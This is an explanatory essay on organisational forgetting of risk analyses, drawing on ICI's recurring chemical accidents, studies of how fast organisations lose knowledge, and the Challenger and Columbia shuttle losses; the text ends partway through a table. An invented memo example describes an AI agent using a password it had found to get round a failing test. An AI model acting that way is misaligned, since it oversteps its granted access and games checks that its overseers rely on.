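# How AI labs and policy bodies forget earlier risk analyses, and what keeps warnings in use

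## What does it mean for an organisation to forget a risk analysis?

Organisational memory is what an organisation retains from its past, in its people, documents, routines, tools and structure, and can use in present decisions. Organisational forgetting is the loss of knowledge an organisation once had, or of its ability to find and use that knowledge. Management scholars have written about both for decades, mostly in relation to productivity and competitiveness. Engineers in dangerous industries took up the subject because they kept investigating accidents similar to ones that had already been investigated.

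A risk analysis is a recorded judgement about a danger, with its reasons, its assumptions and the conditions for revisiting it. AI developers record these judgements in internal memos, safety frameworks, system cards and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. A system card is a report, published with a model, on its abilities, tests and risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments and regulators also write risk analyses, and any of these organisations can reason correctly about a danger and later act as if it had not.

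The chemical industry has an unusually well-documented example. In *Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years* (1976), Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), described pairs of similar accidents at the company, some of them decades apart. In 1956 liquid propylene leaked from a pump in an unventilated building, and the vapour drifted to a furnace about 250 feet away and caught fire, badly burning four men. ICI spent £300,000 on changes, including moving the pumps into an open-sided building where small leaks would disperse. Designers of new plants followed the same advice until 1968, when they almost fully enclosed a compressor house to keep its noise from a neighbouring workshop. By then, Kletz wrote, the reasons for open buildings "had been forgotten". In 1969 ethylene leaked under a different, poorly ventilated compressor house, and the explosion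 killed four men. The report on the explosion came out just as builders finished the first compressor house, and ICI quickly pulled its walls down.

### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

A participant in ICI's discussions of those accidents remarked that "organisations have no memory". Scholars have disagreed about how literally to take the word "memory". *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) reports opinions ranging from Argyris and Schön, who thought organisational memory only a metaphor, to Sandelands and Stablein, who raised the possibility that organisations can think. The usual starting point is a 1991 article by Walsh and Ungson. More than 300 other articles had cited it by the time *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* examined how later authors used it. Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information that can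 inform present decisions, and then asked where it is stored.

Walsh and Ungson named six places where an organisation can keep knowledge, and the lesson of the 1956 fire could have been kept in any of them. Individuals who saw the fire could remember it. The culture, or members' shared habits of thought, could make people uneasy about gas in closed rooms. Routines, which they call "transformations", could require open sides in every new design. The structure of roles could include a safety adviser who checks each drawing. The workplace itself holds knowledge, since an open-sided building disperses leaks even if nobody remembers why it has no walls. Archives outside the company, such as an inspector's files, may hold information the company has lost.

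In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson noticed that Walsh and Ungson's list omits an organisation's own databases and paper files, and assumed that this was an oversight. The list also began as theory, and Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cite no quantitative study. Fiedler and Welpe then surveyed 122 people in multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. They found that stronger organisational memory was associated with writing knowledge down and with electronic communication, though a survey of this kind doesn't establish the cause.

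Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months observing how memory was used at a Silicon Valley company's telephone hotline for personnel questions. In the first few exchanges of a single call about an employee's eye-care benefit, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper, copying details from one to the next. Most of her mental work was knowing which of these to turn to. Similarly, a good archive of risk analyses is useless to someone who does not know to look there.

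*Organizational Memory Studies*, by Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues, surveys a newer school of scholars who reject the picture of memory as a storage bin. These scholars see remembering as a social process in which groups reinterpret the past, negotiate over it and often fight about it. Their objection applies less to a written risk analysis than to a company's story about its founding, because anyone who finds the document can check the words. But it still applies to some extent, because two teams can read the same old memo and disagree about whether it was a warning.

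### Accidental and deliberate forgetting

*Remembrance of things past?* (de Holan and Phillips, 2004) presents a typology of organisational forgetting based on case studies of learning in international business alliances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, arranges the types by whether the loss is accidental or intentional and whether the knowledge is new or established.

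Memory decay is the accidental loss of established knowledge. One example comes from ICI, where a valve leaked gas and a man died in 1928. Investigators warned staff never to rely on a valve alone and recommended slip-plates, solid plates inserted in a pipe to block it completely. By 1967 fitters had stopped using them, and hot oil escaped from a pump under repair and caught fire. Kletz reported that no one knew when or why the practice had lapsed. In the typology, failure to capture is the accidental loss of new knowledge before it becomes established. A project team that worked out a danger but disbanded before writing it up would be an example. The two deliberate kinds of forgetting are unlearning, which discards established knowledge, and avoiding bad habits, which stops harmful new practices, such as those picked up from a partner firm, from becoming established.

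Deliberate forgetting can be healthy. Companies that want to change often have to drop knowledge that ties them to the past, and Easterby-Smith and Lyles (2011), in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting*, add that organisations often keep up practices that no longer serve their purpose. Precautions can also outlast their purpose. For example, a restriction that a lab wrote for a model it has since retired takes staff time and attention away from current dangers. But Easterby-Smith and Lyles also say that managers can forget artfully to escape accountability for poor results, most often when planned job moves take senior people away from where they made their mistakes.

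Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Easterby-Smith and Lyles use "forgetting" for losses that were not necessarily planned and "unlearning" for deliberate ones, while the typology counts both as forgetting. *Organizational forgetting Part I* (Mariano, Casey and Olivera, 2020) reviews the field, finds it fragmented, and sorts the studies by mode (accidental or purposeful) and by subject (knowledge depreciation, knowledge loss or unlearning). Depreciation is a gradual decline in an organisation's stock of know-how, which researchers usually express as the share lost per month or year. Knowledge loss is the disappearance of a particular piece of knowledge, as when the only person who holds it resigns. *Organizational forgetting Part II* (2020), by the same authors, lists an unsettled dispute over whether such losses are prevented by written records and better technology or by social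 networks.

### A rule without its reasons

Forgetting one part of a risk analysis can make the rest useless, so the loss is rarely a steady percentage. An analysis has four parts. The claim states the danger or the precaution, and the reasons support it. The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for those reasons to apply, and the trigger is the event or date that should prompt someone to revisit the analysis. At ICI after 1956, the claim was that pumps handling liquefied gas should be in open-sided buildings. The reasons were that pumps leak and that the vapour forms a large cloud, which spreads until it meets a flame. One assumption was that natural ventilation would disperse small leaks. Any proposal to put up walls would have been a sensible trigger, but Kletz mentions no trigger.

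Claims tend to outlast the other three, since people turn them into rules, checklists and drawings while the reasons stay in a report. Easterby-Smith and Lyles count losing the original rationale for a routine as a separate form of forgetting. Kletz (2003), *The Management of Organisational Change*, gives an example from Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where a heat exchanger fractured in 1998 and the explosions and fire killed two people. An operator there knew to close a certain valve when a temperature fell too low. In a training test he gave the reason as "thermal damage", and the examiner ticked the answer. At the inquiry he admitted that he "had no concept of what that meant".

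The rule covered only one valve, but the reason for it also applied to the heat exchanger. Very cold metal turns brittle and may break if something warms it suddenly. On the day of the accident, the flow of warm oil had stopped, the exchanger had cooled to –48°C, and ice had formed on the outside. Nobody there realised that restarting the warm flow could crack it. Esso had also intended to carry out a hazard and operability study, a methodical search for the ways a plant can depart from its design, but kept postponing it and eventually forgot it.

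Knowing the reasons for a precaution does not guarantee that people will take it. ICI publicised the lessons of the 1969 ethylene explosion widely, but in 1971 an unventilated hydrogen compressor house exploded. Staff thought the reasons did not apply to hydrogen because it dispersed readily by itself. Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020), by a former official of the British safety regulator, criticises many companies for confusing communicating lessons with learning them, and argues that something has to change, preferably the equipment, for a lesson to last.

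Still, a person who knows the reasons can at least use them in an argument. The ICI engineers recommended in 1976 that each standard carry a note explaining why the company had adopted it. Fifty years later, Morse makes much the same case in *Corporate memory matters*, written for the British rail safety body RSSB. Morse argues that people weaken safety defences when they change something without knowing why the change is unwise, and that reorganisation speeds up the loss of colleagues who could have told them.

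### Telling forgetting from its neighbours

An organisation can depart from an earlier warning without having forgotten it. Reasoned revision means changing an earlier risk judgement after stating it and answering its reasons. Overruling means going ahead while knowing the earlier warning and its reasons. Suppression means deliberately keeping a warning from people who might act on it. A warning can also be known in one part of an organisation but not used in another. Kletz thought this had happened before the 1969 explosion. The knowledge from 1956 "was not lost", he thought, but either one part of ICI had not passed it to another or the people who received it had missed its significance. In other cases, the organisation never fully learned the lesson. After a pressurised filter door crushed an operator in 1965, ICI made fewer changes than Kletz would later have wanted, because staff had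 not fully recognised that the design made such an accident almost inevitable.

These distinctions matter because the problems need different solutions. For example, better records will not help if a director has read the warning but puts the launch date first.

The retrieval test, which sorts most cases, consists of two questions: could the people deciding have found the earlier reasoning, and did they answer it? "Could have found" means that a competent newcomer could have found it by searching in the time available. Easterby-Smith and Lyles describe the storeroom of the glassmaker Pilkington, where each box of old records has a barcode identifying the person who deposited it, but there is no list of the contents. Although Pilkington has kept the records, a newcomer could not find anything in them, because a searcher has to guess who would have cared about the subject, and that person may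 have left long ago.

An invented case shows how the test works. In March 2025 a security engineer at an AI developer writes a memo advising against giving AI agents live passwords to the company's code store during tests. She reports that in 2 of 40 trial runs, an agent used a password it had found to get round a failing test. She assumes that staff read the agents' logs once a week, and asks for her advice to be reviewed if that changes. The head of infrastructure agrees and adds a line to the set-up checklist banning live passwords in tests. The engineer leaves in November 2025. In June 2026 a new head of infrastructure, under pressure to speed up testing, deletes the line. The deletion alone does not show whether the company forgot the engineer's analysis.

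| What lay behind the deletion | Could those deciding find the reasoning? | Did they answer it? | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo sat in the departed engineer's private folder and nobody else remembered it | No | No | Forgetting |
| The new head read the memo, noted that staff now check logs within minutes, and recorded why the old danger no longer held | Yes | Yes | Reasoned revision |
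| The new head read the memo, had no answer to it, and deleted the line to meet a deadline | Yes | No | Overruling |
| A director had removed the memo from the shared files so that it would not slow testing | No | No | Suppression |
| The security team still used the memo, but nobody there sent it to the new head | No | No | Failure to pass a warning on |

Three of the rows have the same pair of answers, so a "no" to the first question should be followed by asking what made the reasoning unavailable. Suppose instead that the checklist line linked to the memo, but the new head never clicked the link. This case is harder to classify. It is closest to forgetting, since the new head acted without the knowledge, but better filing would not fix it. The company would need a routine that makes somebody open the link.

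American administrative law holds federal agencies to a similar standard. Under the change-in-position doctrine, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in a 2025 case about the Food and Drug Administration, a court first asks whether an agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the agency must have shown that it was aware of the change and given good reasons for the new policy.

### The problem of hindsight

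Calling something forgetting implies that the earlier analysis deserved to be remembered, and hindsight makes that judgement unreliable. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms, which don't lead to inquiries. In 1966 a coal tip collapsed in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The official report found that someone had recognised the basic cause and warned of it forty years earlier, but that finding doesn't show how many warnings about other tips were false alarms.

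Kletz's newsletter, which quotes the Aberfan report, has the same weakness, because he chose accidents that recurred. If ICI remembered a lesson for fifty years, there was no second accident for him to write about. He did warn readers against picking from the past only the events that suit their views, and wrote that history "can be invented by omission and selection".

It helps to judge an analysis by whether it was sound when it was written rather than by whether events bore it out. It was sound if it stated its assumptions and its reasoning followed from the evidence available then. An analysis that put the chance of an accident at one in ten may be sound even if no accident follows, and a wild guess may come true. The retrieval test doesn't even require the analysis to be sound. A later team passes if it finds the warning and answers it, even if the warning was mistaken, and fails if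 it never sees the warning, whatever happens next.

The cases that come to light are still a biased sample. A researcher who starts from a disaster has a good chance of finding an earlier warning somewhere in the files. It would be fairer to take every risk analysis an organisation wrote in some period and follow each one forward, including the false alarms. From case histories alone, we can learn that forgetting occurs and how it works, but not how common it is or whether it does more harm than heeding every alarm would.

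ICI's enclosed compressor house is a useful example because, as far as Kletz records, nobody was hurt there. Engineers in 1968 could have argued either way about whether a quieter workshop was worth some added risk of explosion, or looked for another way to cut the noise. The designers did neither because they did not know about the added risk.

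## How fast do organisations lose what they have learned?

Kletz's accident histories show that a company can lose a lesson in little more than a decade, but they can't give a rate of loss. Researchers who study production have tried to estimate one. Factories that make the same product repeatedly usually record the labour hours each unit took. If the hours per unit rise while the plant and the design stay the same, the workforce may have lost some of what it knew.

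### How researchers estimate the loss

The method starts from the learning curve, which describes how a product tends to become cheaper to make as a company makes more of it. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) traces the idea to T. P. Wright, whose 1936 estimates led engineers to expect the labour in each aircraft to fall by about 20% whenever the total number built doubled. The curve assumes that knowledge accumulates and lasts indefinitely, so a plane built fifteen years ago adds as much to a company's experience as one built last month. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists reasons to doubt that knowledge lasts this way: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay.

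In a 1990 study of wartime shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple let the stock of experience shrink by a fixed proportion each month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, and q(t−1) is the number of units the company finished the month before. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing depreciates and the equation gives the classic curve. If λ is 0.9, a tenth of the stock disappears every month and only new production can replace it.

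Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they take the number of units a company made and the labour hours it used, and find the value of λ that best reproduces the hours. They estimate the strength of learning at the same time, from a second equation in which labour per unit falls as K rises.

The half-life, the time in which half the stock disappears if production stops, follows in two steps. With no new output, q is zero, and after h months the stock is λ^h times its original size. Setting λ^h equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

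h = ln 0.5 / ln λ

The same formula works for any period, and it gives the half-life in units of the period that λ covers. If a company retains 61% of its experience over a year, the half-life is −0.693 / −0.494, or about 1.4 years. If it retains 47.4% over a month, the half-life is −0.693 / −0.747, or 0.93 months (about four weeks).

Under steady production, the stock of experience levels off at K = q / (1 − λ), where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. For example, a factory that builds two planes a month and retains 96% of its experience each month will never have more than about 50 planes' worth. On the classic learning curve, which assumes no forgetting, it would have 240 planes' worth after ten years.

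### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the yards that built Liberty ships, cargo ships that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated that λ, the share of its experience a yard keeps from one month to the next, was about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3.2% of its experience left after a year.

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, applied the approach to a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza shops in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees of the same corporation. The cost of each pizza fell significantly as shops gained experience, but the experience depreciated quickly. Suñé and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, give the retention rate as 47.4% a month.

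Benkard's data came from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Direct labour fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had needed, then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, in March 1980. A classic learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well, but left roughly two-fifths of the variation in labour unexplained over the whole run. When Benkard let experience depreciate, the unexplained share fell below a tenth. His preferred estimate of λ was 0.96 a month, which leaves 61% of experience after a year.

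| Study | Product | Retained per month | Retained after a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | About 75% | 3.2% | 2.4 months |
| Darr, Argote and Epple | Pizzas | 47.4% | About 0.01% | 4 weeks |
| Benkard | Airliners | 96% | 61% | 17 months |

These figures are easy to misread. Lockheed kept 61% of its experience each year and lost 39%, and a reader who swapped the two would get a half-life of about nine months. Benkard seems to have made mistakes in describing the two previous studies. He put their λ between 0.75 and 0.85 and concluded that 5–15% of experience survived each year, but twelve months at 0.75 leaves 3.2%. He probably also treated the weekly pizza estimate as monthly. Its monthly retention of 47.4% is the same as 83% a week, and 83% falls inside his range. At 83% a month, 11% would remain after a year, but at 83% a week almost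 nothing would.

That last figure shouldn't be taken literally either. The study didn't test what staff remembered after a pizza shop had closed for a year, and a closed shop would still have its ovens and recipes. The estimate describes how much weight recent weeks carry in explaining current costs, and extending it to a year assumes that the same proportion of knowledge keeps disappearing.

When the stock of experience, K, halves, productivity falls by less than half. In Benkard's estimates, labour per plane varies with K^−0.63, so halving K multiplies the hours per plane by 2^0.63, or about 1.55. After a seventeen-month stoppage, long enough to halve K, Lockheed would have needed about 55% more labour for the next plane, but still far less than a company building its first.

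Benkard also asked how much experience carried over between versions of the same aircraft. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and built it in the same plants. He estimated that only about 70% of experience with one version counted towards the other, and that the first of the new planes needed about 25% more labour than an old one would have. Assuming complete carry-over instead lowers the estimate of λ from 0.960 to 0.952, which reduces yearly retention from 61% to 55%.

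### How firm are the numbers?

Thompson (2007) re-examined the shipyard estimate in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, using richer data assembled from primary sources in the US National Archives. The data let him account for changes in the mix of ships and try other forms of the learning curve. He found rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported", and thought the true rate might be zero.

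Benkard argues that forgetting is hard to detect in wartime production because military contracts tend to produce smooth output. When output is smooth, a factory that learns at 20% and forgets nothing may produce the same data as one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. Telling them apart requires an interruption or a sharp slowdown. Lockheed's erratic output was therefore an advantage, although the company's troubles introduce other possible explanations for the rising hours.

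Benkard tested several other explanations. A machinists' strike in late 1977 came when output was already very low, and adding it to the model explained little. The prices of oil and aluminium and the cost of speeding up and slowing down the line also explained little. But he had very little data on materials, and a shortage of one part need not affect the world price of aluminium. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes how Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski re-examined the L-1011 alongside the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the MD-80's costs as company economists in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. Once the three included shortages of labour and parts, forgetting played a much smaller role.

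The published estimates therefore range from no loss at all to the loss of nearly everything within a few months, and those for the two best-known industrial cases both shrank on re-examination. They support only the conclusion that experience can depreciate, at a rate that depends heavily on the work and on how researchers model it, so no single estimate should be quoted as the speed at which organisations forget.

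### Why the knowledge goes

The equation uses a single λ for every kind of loss. Benkard points out that a firm's experience can shrink even though "no individual is forgetting anything", because experienced workers leave and novices replace them. A manager would want to know whether the loss comes from forgetting or turnover, since refresher training helps people who are out of practice but does nothing about resignations.

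People get out of practice. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid 35 volunteers to spend four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical apparatus, then brought them back up to 114 days later to do it again. Thirty-one produced usable data. He found that forgetting was related to how much a person had learned and how much time had passed, but not to how quickly they had learned. He also notes that forgetting may be considerable for procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, but negligible for continuous ones, such as riding a bicycle.

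Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effects of staff turnover and decaying skills. Both contributed to forgetting, and the effect of turnover was twice as large.

Earlier researchers had looked for an effect of turnover and found none. Hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity in the shipyards that Argote, Beckman and Epple studied, and Darr, Argote and Epple suspected an effect in the pizza shops but could not confirm it. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, thought that a brief disruption might not show up in data with long gaps between observations. They therefore recorded who worked each of 225 shifts on a line where staff cut salted cod with mechanical saws.

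At first about three permanent employees staffed the line, and they worked more than 20% faster than the company's standard. To meet a seasonal peak, the company added workers, many of them temporary, bringing the total to between six and ten. Efficiency fell to about 20% below the standard, partly because the newcomers were cautious near the blade, and it dropped again whenever another novice joined. When the line went back to experienced staff, efficiency rose above the standard again.

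López and Suñé count any fall in average experience as forgetting. "Dilution" would be more accurate, because the permanent workers could presumably cut cod as well as ever and the company had lost no knowledge. Still, the case shows that abrupt hiring alone can make an organisation less competent, and that competence can fall in steps rather than at a steady percentage rate.

Companies can also lose knowledge when people change jobs internally. Lockheed's union contract gave senior workers a claim on better vacant positions and the right to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people, each of whom then had to learn a new job. Benkard thinks this multiplied the effect of ordinary turnover, and a count of resignations would have left out most of that effect.

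### How structure softens the effect of turnover

Argote, Beckman and Epple suspected that the way the shipyards organised work had protected them from the effects of turnover. Suñé and Fernandez describe two later attempts to examine this idea. In one, a 1992 computer simulation by Carley, teams often learned faster than hierarchies, but hierarchies suffered less when people left. The hierarchies stored information at several levels, and their managers limited the damage any one newcomer could do.

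In a 2006 experiment with real groups, Rao and Argote varied whether members had specified roles and routines and whether some members were replaced partway through. Groups with clear roles and routines performed better when there was turnover, but structure made no difference when there was none. Groups that kept their members also improved more than those that did not, so structure reduced the harm from turnover without eliminating it.

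Suñé and Fernandez used 52 interviews to study 33 changes of lecturer or coordinator across 25 courses in a university management department. On average, interviewees thought that a new lecturer needed at least three semesters to master a course, and four times the normal preparation time in the first semester. The changes were less disruptive where coordinators had standardised the course and written down its materials, and more disruptive where each lecturer had specialised in part of the content. The study relied on recollections from one department and did not measure teaching quality, but its findings are consistent with Rao and Argote's experiment.

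Suñé and Fernandez also cite a study by Glebbeek and Bax of the offices of a temporary employment agency. It found some support for a curved relationship between turnover and performance, in which high turnover hurt performance but low turnover had no effect or even helped.

### What carries over to a risk analysis

None of the rates above applies to a written warning, because they measure how many hours people need for work they do repeatedly. A memo about a danger stays intact even if nobody opens it for years, but people become less familiar with it and can forget that it exists.

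Staff have few chances to refresh that familiarity. Each new plane added to Lockheed's experience, but a risk analysis is used only when somebody proposes a change that it bears on, so q in the equation may be zero for years at a time. The loss is also harder to notice. Lockheed's managers could see the hours rise from one plane to the next, but an AI developer whose staff have forgotten why a safeguard exists may see no change in anything it measures until there is an accident.

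A warning's effect depends on whether anyone who understands it is still there and takes part in the decision. Average experience, which matters so much in cod cutting, is a poor guide to this. One engineer who remembered the 1956 fire and came to the right design meeting might have kept the walls off ICI's compressor house, even if everyone else there was new.

When only one person at a company understands an analysis, the company keeps that knowledge until the person leaves and then loses all of it at once, whereas steady depreciation would be gradual. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each person who understands the analysis has an 80% chance of staying at the company each year. With one such person, the chance that anyone there still understands it after five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With three who leave independently of one another, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.33)^3, or about 70%.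 That second figure is probably too high, because colleagues often leave together, for instance when a lab breaks up a safety team.

Benkard's finding about the two versions of the L-1011 is loosely comparable to how lessons about danger carry over between similar cases. People can misjudge the similarity, as ICI's staff did when they decided that the ethylene explosion was irrelevant to hydrogen. But Benkard's 70% reflects how many assembly tasks the two planes shared, whereas whether an argument about one AI model applies to its successor depends on whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

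Rao and Argote's result is the most useful of these findings for risk work. Roles and routines help newcomers perform a task, but a routine can outlast the reasons for it, as the valve routine at Longford did. It would help more to assign someone to find the earlier reasoning before a change goes ahead.

Such a role makes an organisation vulnerable to losing the person who holds it. In Suñé and Fernandez's department, the coordinators held most of the knowledge that protected their courses when lecturers left. When a coordinator left, the course changed more than when a lecturer left, and took much longer to settle.

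## Why does the memory of danger fade even where records survive?

Knowledge of a danger is harder to keep than a factory's know-how, because when people act on it successfully, nothing happens. If one of ICI's open-sided pump buildings never had a fire, the open sides may have prevented one, or there may never have been much risk, and the two cases look the same. But the precaution's drawbacks, such as noise in the workshop next door, are obvious every day.

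### What ten quiet years are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little a few years without an accident should count as evidence of safety. Suppose managers think it 50% likely that a hazard is real and would cause an accident in one year out of fifty, on average, and 50% likely that there is no hazard. They drop the precaution against it, and ten years pass without an accident. They should still think it about 45% likely that the hazard is real.

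If the hazard is real, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. If there is no hazard, the chance is 1. So

P(real, given ten quiet years) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

The managers should now think it 45% likely that the hazard is real, hardly less than before. They would need about 146 years without an accident to lower that probability to 5%, whereas one accident would immediately show that the hazard is real.

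Quiet years are even weaker evidence against a hazard if the managers keep the precaution. If the precaution prevents nine accidents out of ten, a real hazard will cause an accident only once in 500 years, and ten quiet years should lower the managers' belief that the hazard is real from 50% to 49.5%. If it prevents every accident, the quiet years are no evidence about whether they need it.

### Do organisations remember their failures?

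Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how long organisations retain what they learn from failures and from successes. They analysed more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, choosing launches because success and failure are easy to tell apart. They estimated how a launch's chance of failure depended on the organisation's earlier successes and failures, allowing the effect of both to fade over time. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the management magazine strategy+business.

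Those rates imply that knowledge gained from failures has a half-life of about six years, compared with eight months for knowledge gained from successes, so lessons from accidents seem to last relatively well. But only new failures replace what is lost, and good prevention makes them rare. With 89% retained each year, about 14% of a lesson would remain after seventeen years.

Near misses could also renew the memory of danger, but Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn little from them. In October 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. NASA barely investigated. A few months later foam destroyed Columbia, and a major inquiry recommended 29 changes. Desai says NASA did so little after the Atlantis flight because it counted the flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds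 organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

The statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure is weaker than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses random data to test the usual method, which relates the chance of failure to running totals of past successes and failures. Each simulated organisation made 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so none of them learned anything. The method still tended to indicate that past failures made future ones less likely.

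Part of the error is an artifact of the method. If attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, a new group starts after each failure, so every group except possibly the last is a run of successes ending in a failure. Within a group, the failure always comes after the most successes, so the method estimates that past successes raise the risk of failure. To match an overall failure rate that never changed, it must then estimate that past failures lower the risk.

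*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also applies a method without this flaw to more than 111,000 American liver transplants, and finds no direct evidence that hospitals did better after a patient's death. It lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use the older approach but does not reanalyse their data, and it says the extra controls in such studies may reduce the problem. The 89% and 34% figures are therefore only suggestive. A later study, *Driven to Distraction*, calls the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure "inconclusive and even conflicting".

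### Attention swings back

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines what companies do after a serious error rather than whether they fail again. It develops a theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tests it on 146 firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these firms, 48 had a serious drug error, one that can force a company to withdraw a drug or put a new boxed warning on its label.

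After an error, drug firms applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. This extra caution declined over time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler think the causes include staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without errors (UT Austin News, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 2016). Polidoro said that no firm in the sample managed to be equally good at safety and at its other goals.

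The study calls the decline "forgetting", but patents and trials measure where a company puts its effort. A firm whose trials return to normal may still remember the error, or may have finished the extra tests that the error made necessary. The data do show that attention can move on while the records survive. The shuttle accidents are not separate support for the theory, since the researchers used them to build it.

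Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the theory into a computer simulation. Simulated firms that paid more attention to safety had fewer errors, and so accumulated less knowledge from failure. The simulation contains no new data, but it shows that a lack of errors can limit learning even in a firm that is trying hard to be safe.

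### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven. Foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing during launch.

NASA learned much from the first shuttle accident. By the time shuttles flew again in 1988, it had moved control of the programme to headquarters and set up a safety office there. It had also reviewed every problem on its list of critical items and begun recording all anomalies to track trends. Engineers, who had attended only the lower-level reviews before a launch, could now take part in all of them. NASA also promised to put safety ahead of the schedule and to treat the shuttle as an experimental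 vehicle for as long as it flew.

Some of these reforms were weak from the start. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, writes in *System Effects* that the new safety office never received the direct authority that the Challenger inquiry had called for. Safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Other reforms eroded. Budgets fell, NASA cut its safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take over the work, and trend analysis deteriorated. By the time of Columbia's last flight, managers were trying to meet a February 2004 launch date for part of the International Space Station, and some employees were working evenings and weekends.

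The records survived all of this. The Rogers Commission's public report on Challenger had one chapter on schedule pressure and another on NASA's "silent" safety programme. Outside panels in 1990 and 1999 again criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle. The records on foam were thinner. Before Challenger, worried engineers had left a trail of memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that investigators found no such trail about foam. NASA had never tested or analysed what would happen if foam from that part of the tank hit the front edge of a wing, so it had no analysis of that danger to forget. But it did fail to use the more general lesson about flying with damage that nobody could explain.

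Vaughan doubts that "forgetting" is the right word even for that. In her view, NASA learned "incomplete lessons" because the Rogers Commission mostly blamed individual managers and poor procedures. It said little about the budget decisions, many made by the White House and Congress, that put those managers under pressure. She thinks nobody can know how much of the decline came from fading attention, and points out that any accidents the reforms prevented are invisible in hindsight.

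The results of the retrieval test are mixed here too. Anyone at NASA could have found the Rogers report on the Challenger accident, but even after the Columbia accident, many staff believed the two had nothing in common. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, people had come to believe the system was safe because there had been so many reforms since Challenger.

The shuttle flew 87 missions in a row without a major accident before Columbia was lost in 2003. That record was some evidence of safety. The shuttle's actual rate of loss up to then was two in 113 flights, or about one in 57. If the true risk was one in fifty per flight, a run of 87 safe returns had a 17% chance of happening, so someone who thought that risk 50% likely should have lowered their estimate to about 15%. But this calculation treats every safe return as uneventful. The part of the tank whose foam later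 destroyed Columbia had lost foam on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and some foam may have come off on every flight.

### How a departure becomes normal

Vaughan had studied the O-ring decisions before Columbia's last mission. She found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed.

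The process begins when engineers see a problem that the design was supposed to rule out. They study it, decide that the vehicle can tolerate it, and let the next flight go ahead, perhaps with a temporary fix. That decision becomes a precedent. When the problem recurs, engineers compare it with the previous incident instead of the original design, and if the two are similar, they take the similarity as a sign that they understand the problem. NASA called such an anomaly "in-family". If a later flight suffers somewhat worse damage and still lands safely, engineers come to see that level of damage as familiar too.

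A low risk rating also means that nobody pays for tests. When someone later becomes alarmed, they have no data to support their concern, and managers ask for proof that flying is dangerous when they should require proof that it is safe.

| Stage | O-rings before Challenger | Foam before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | The design did not allow for erosion of the seals | The design did not allow for debris strikes |
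| First departure | Erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, and engineers judged it tolerable | Foam damaged tiles on the first flight, and NASA treated this as maintenance |
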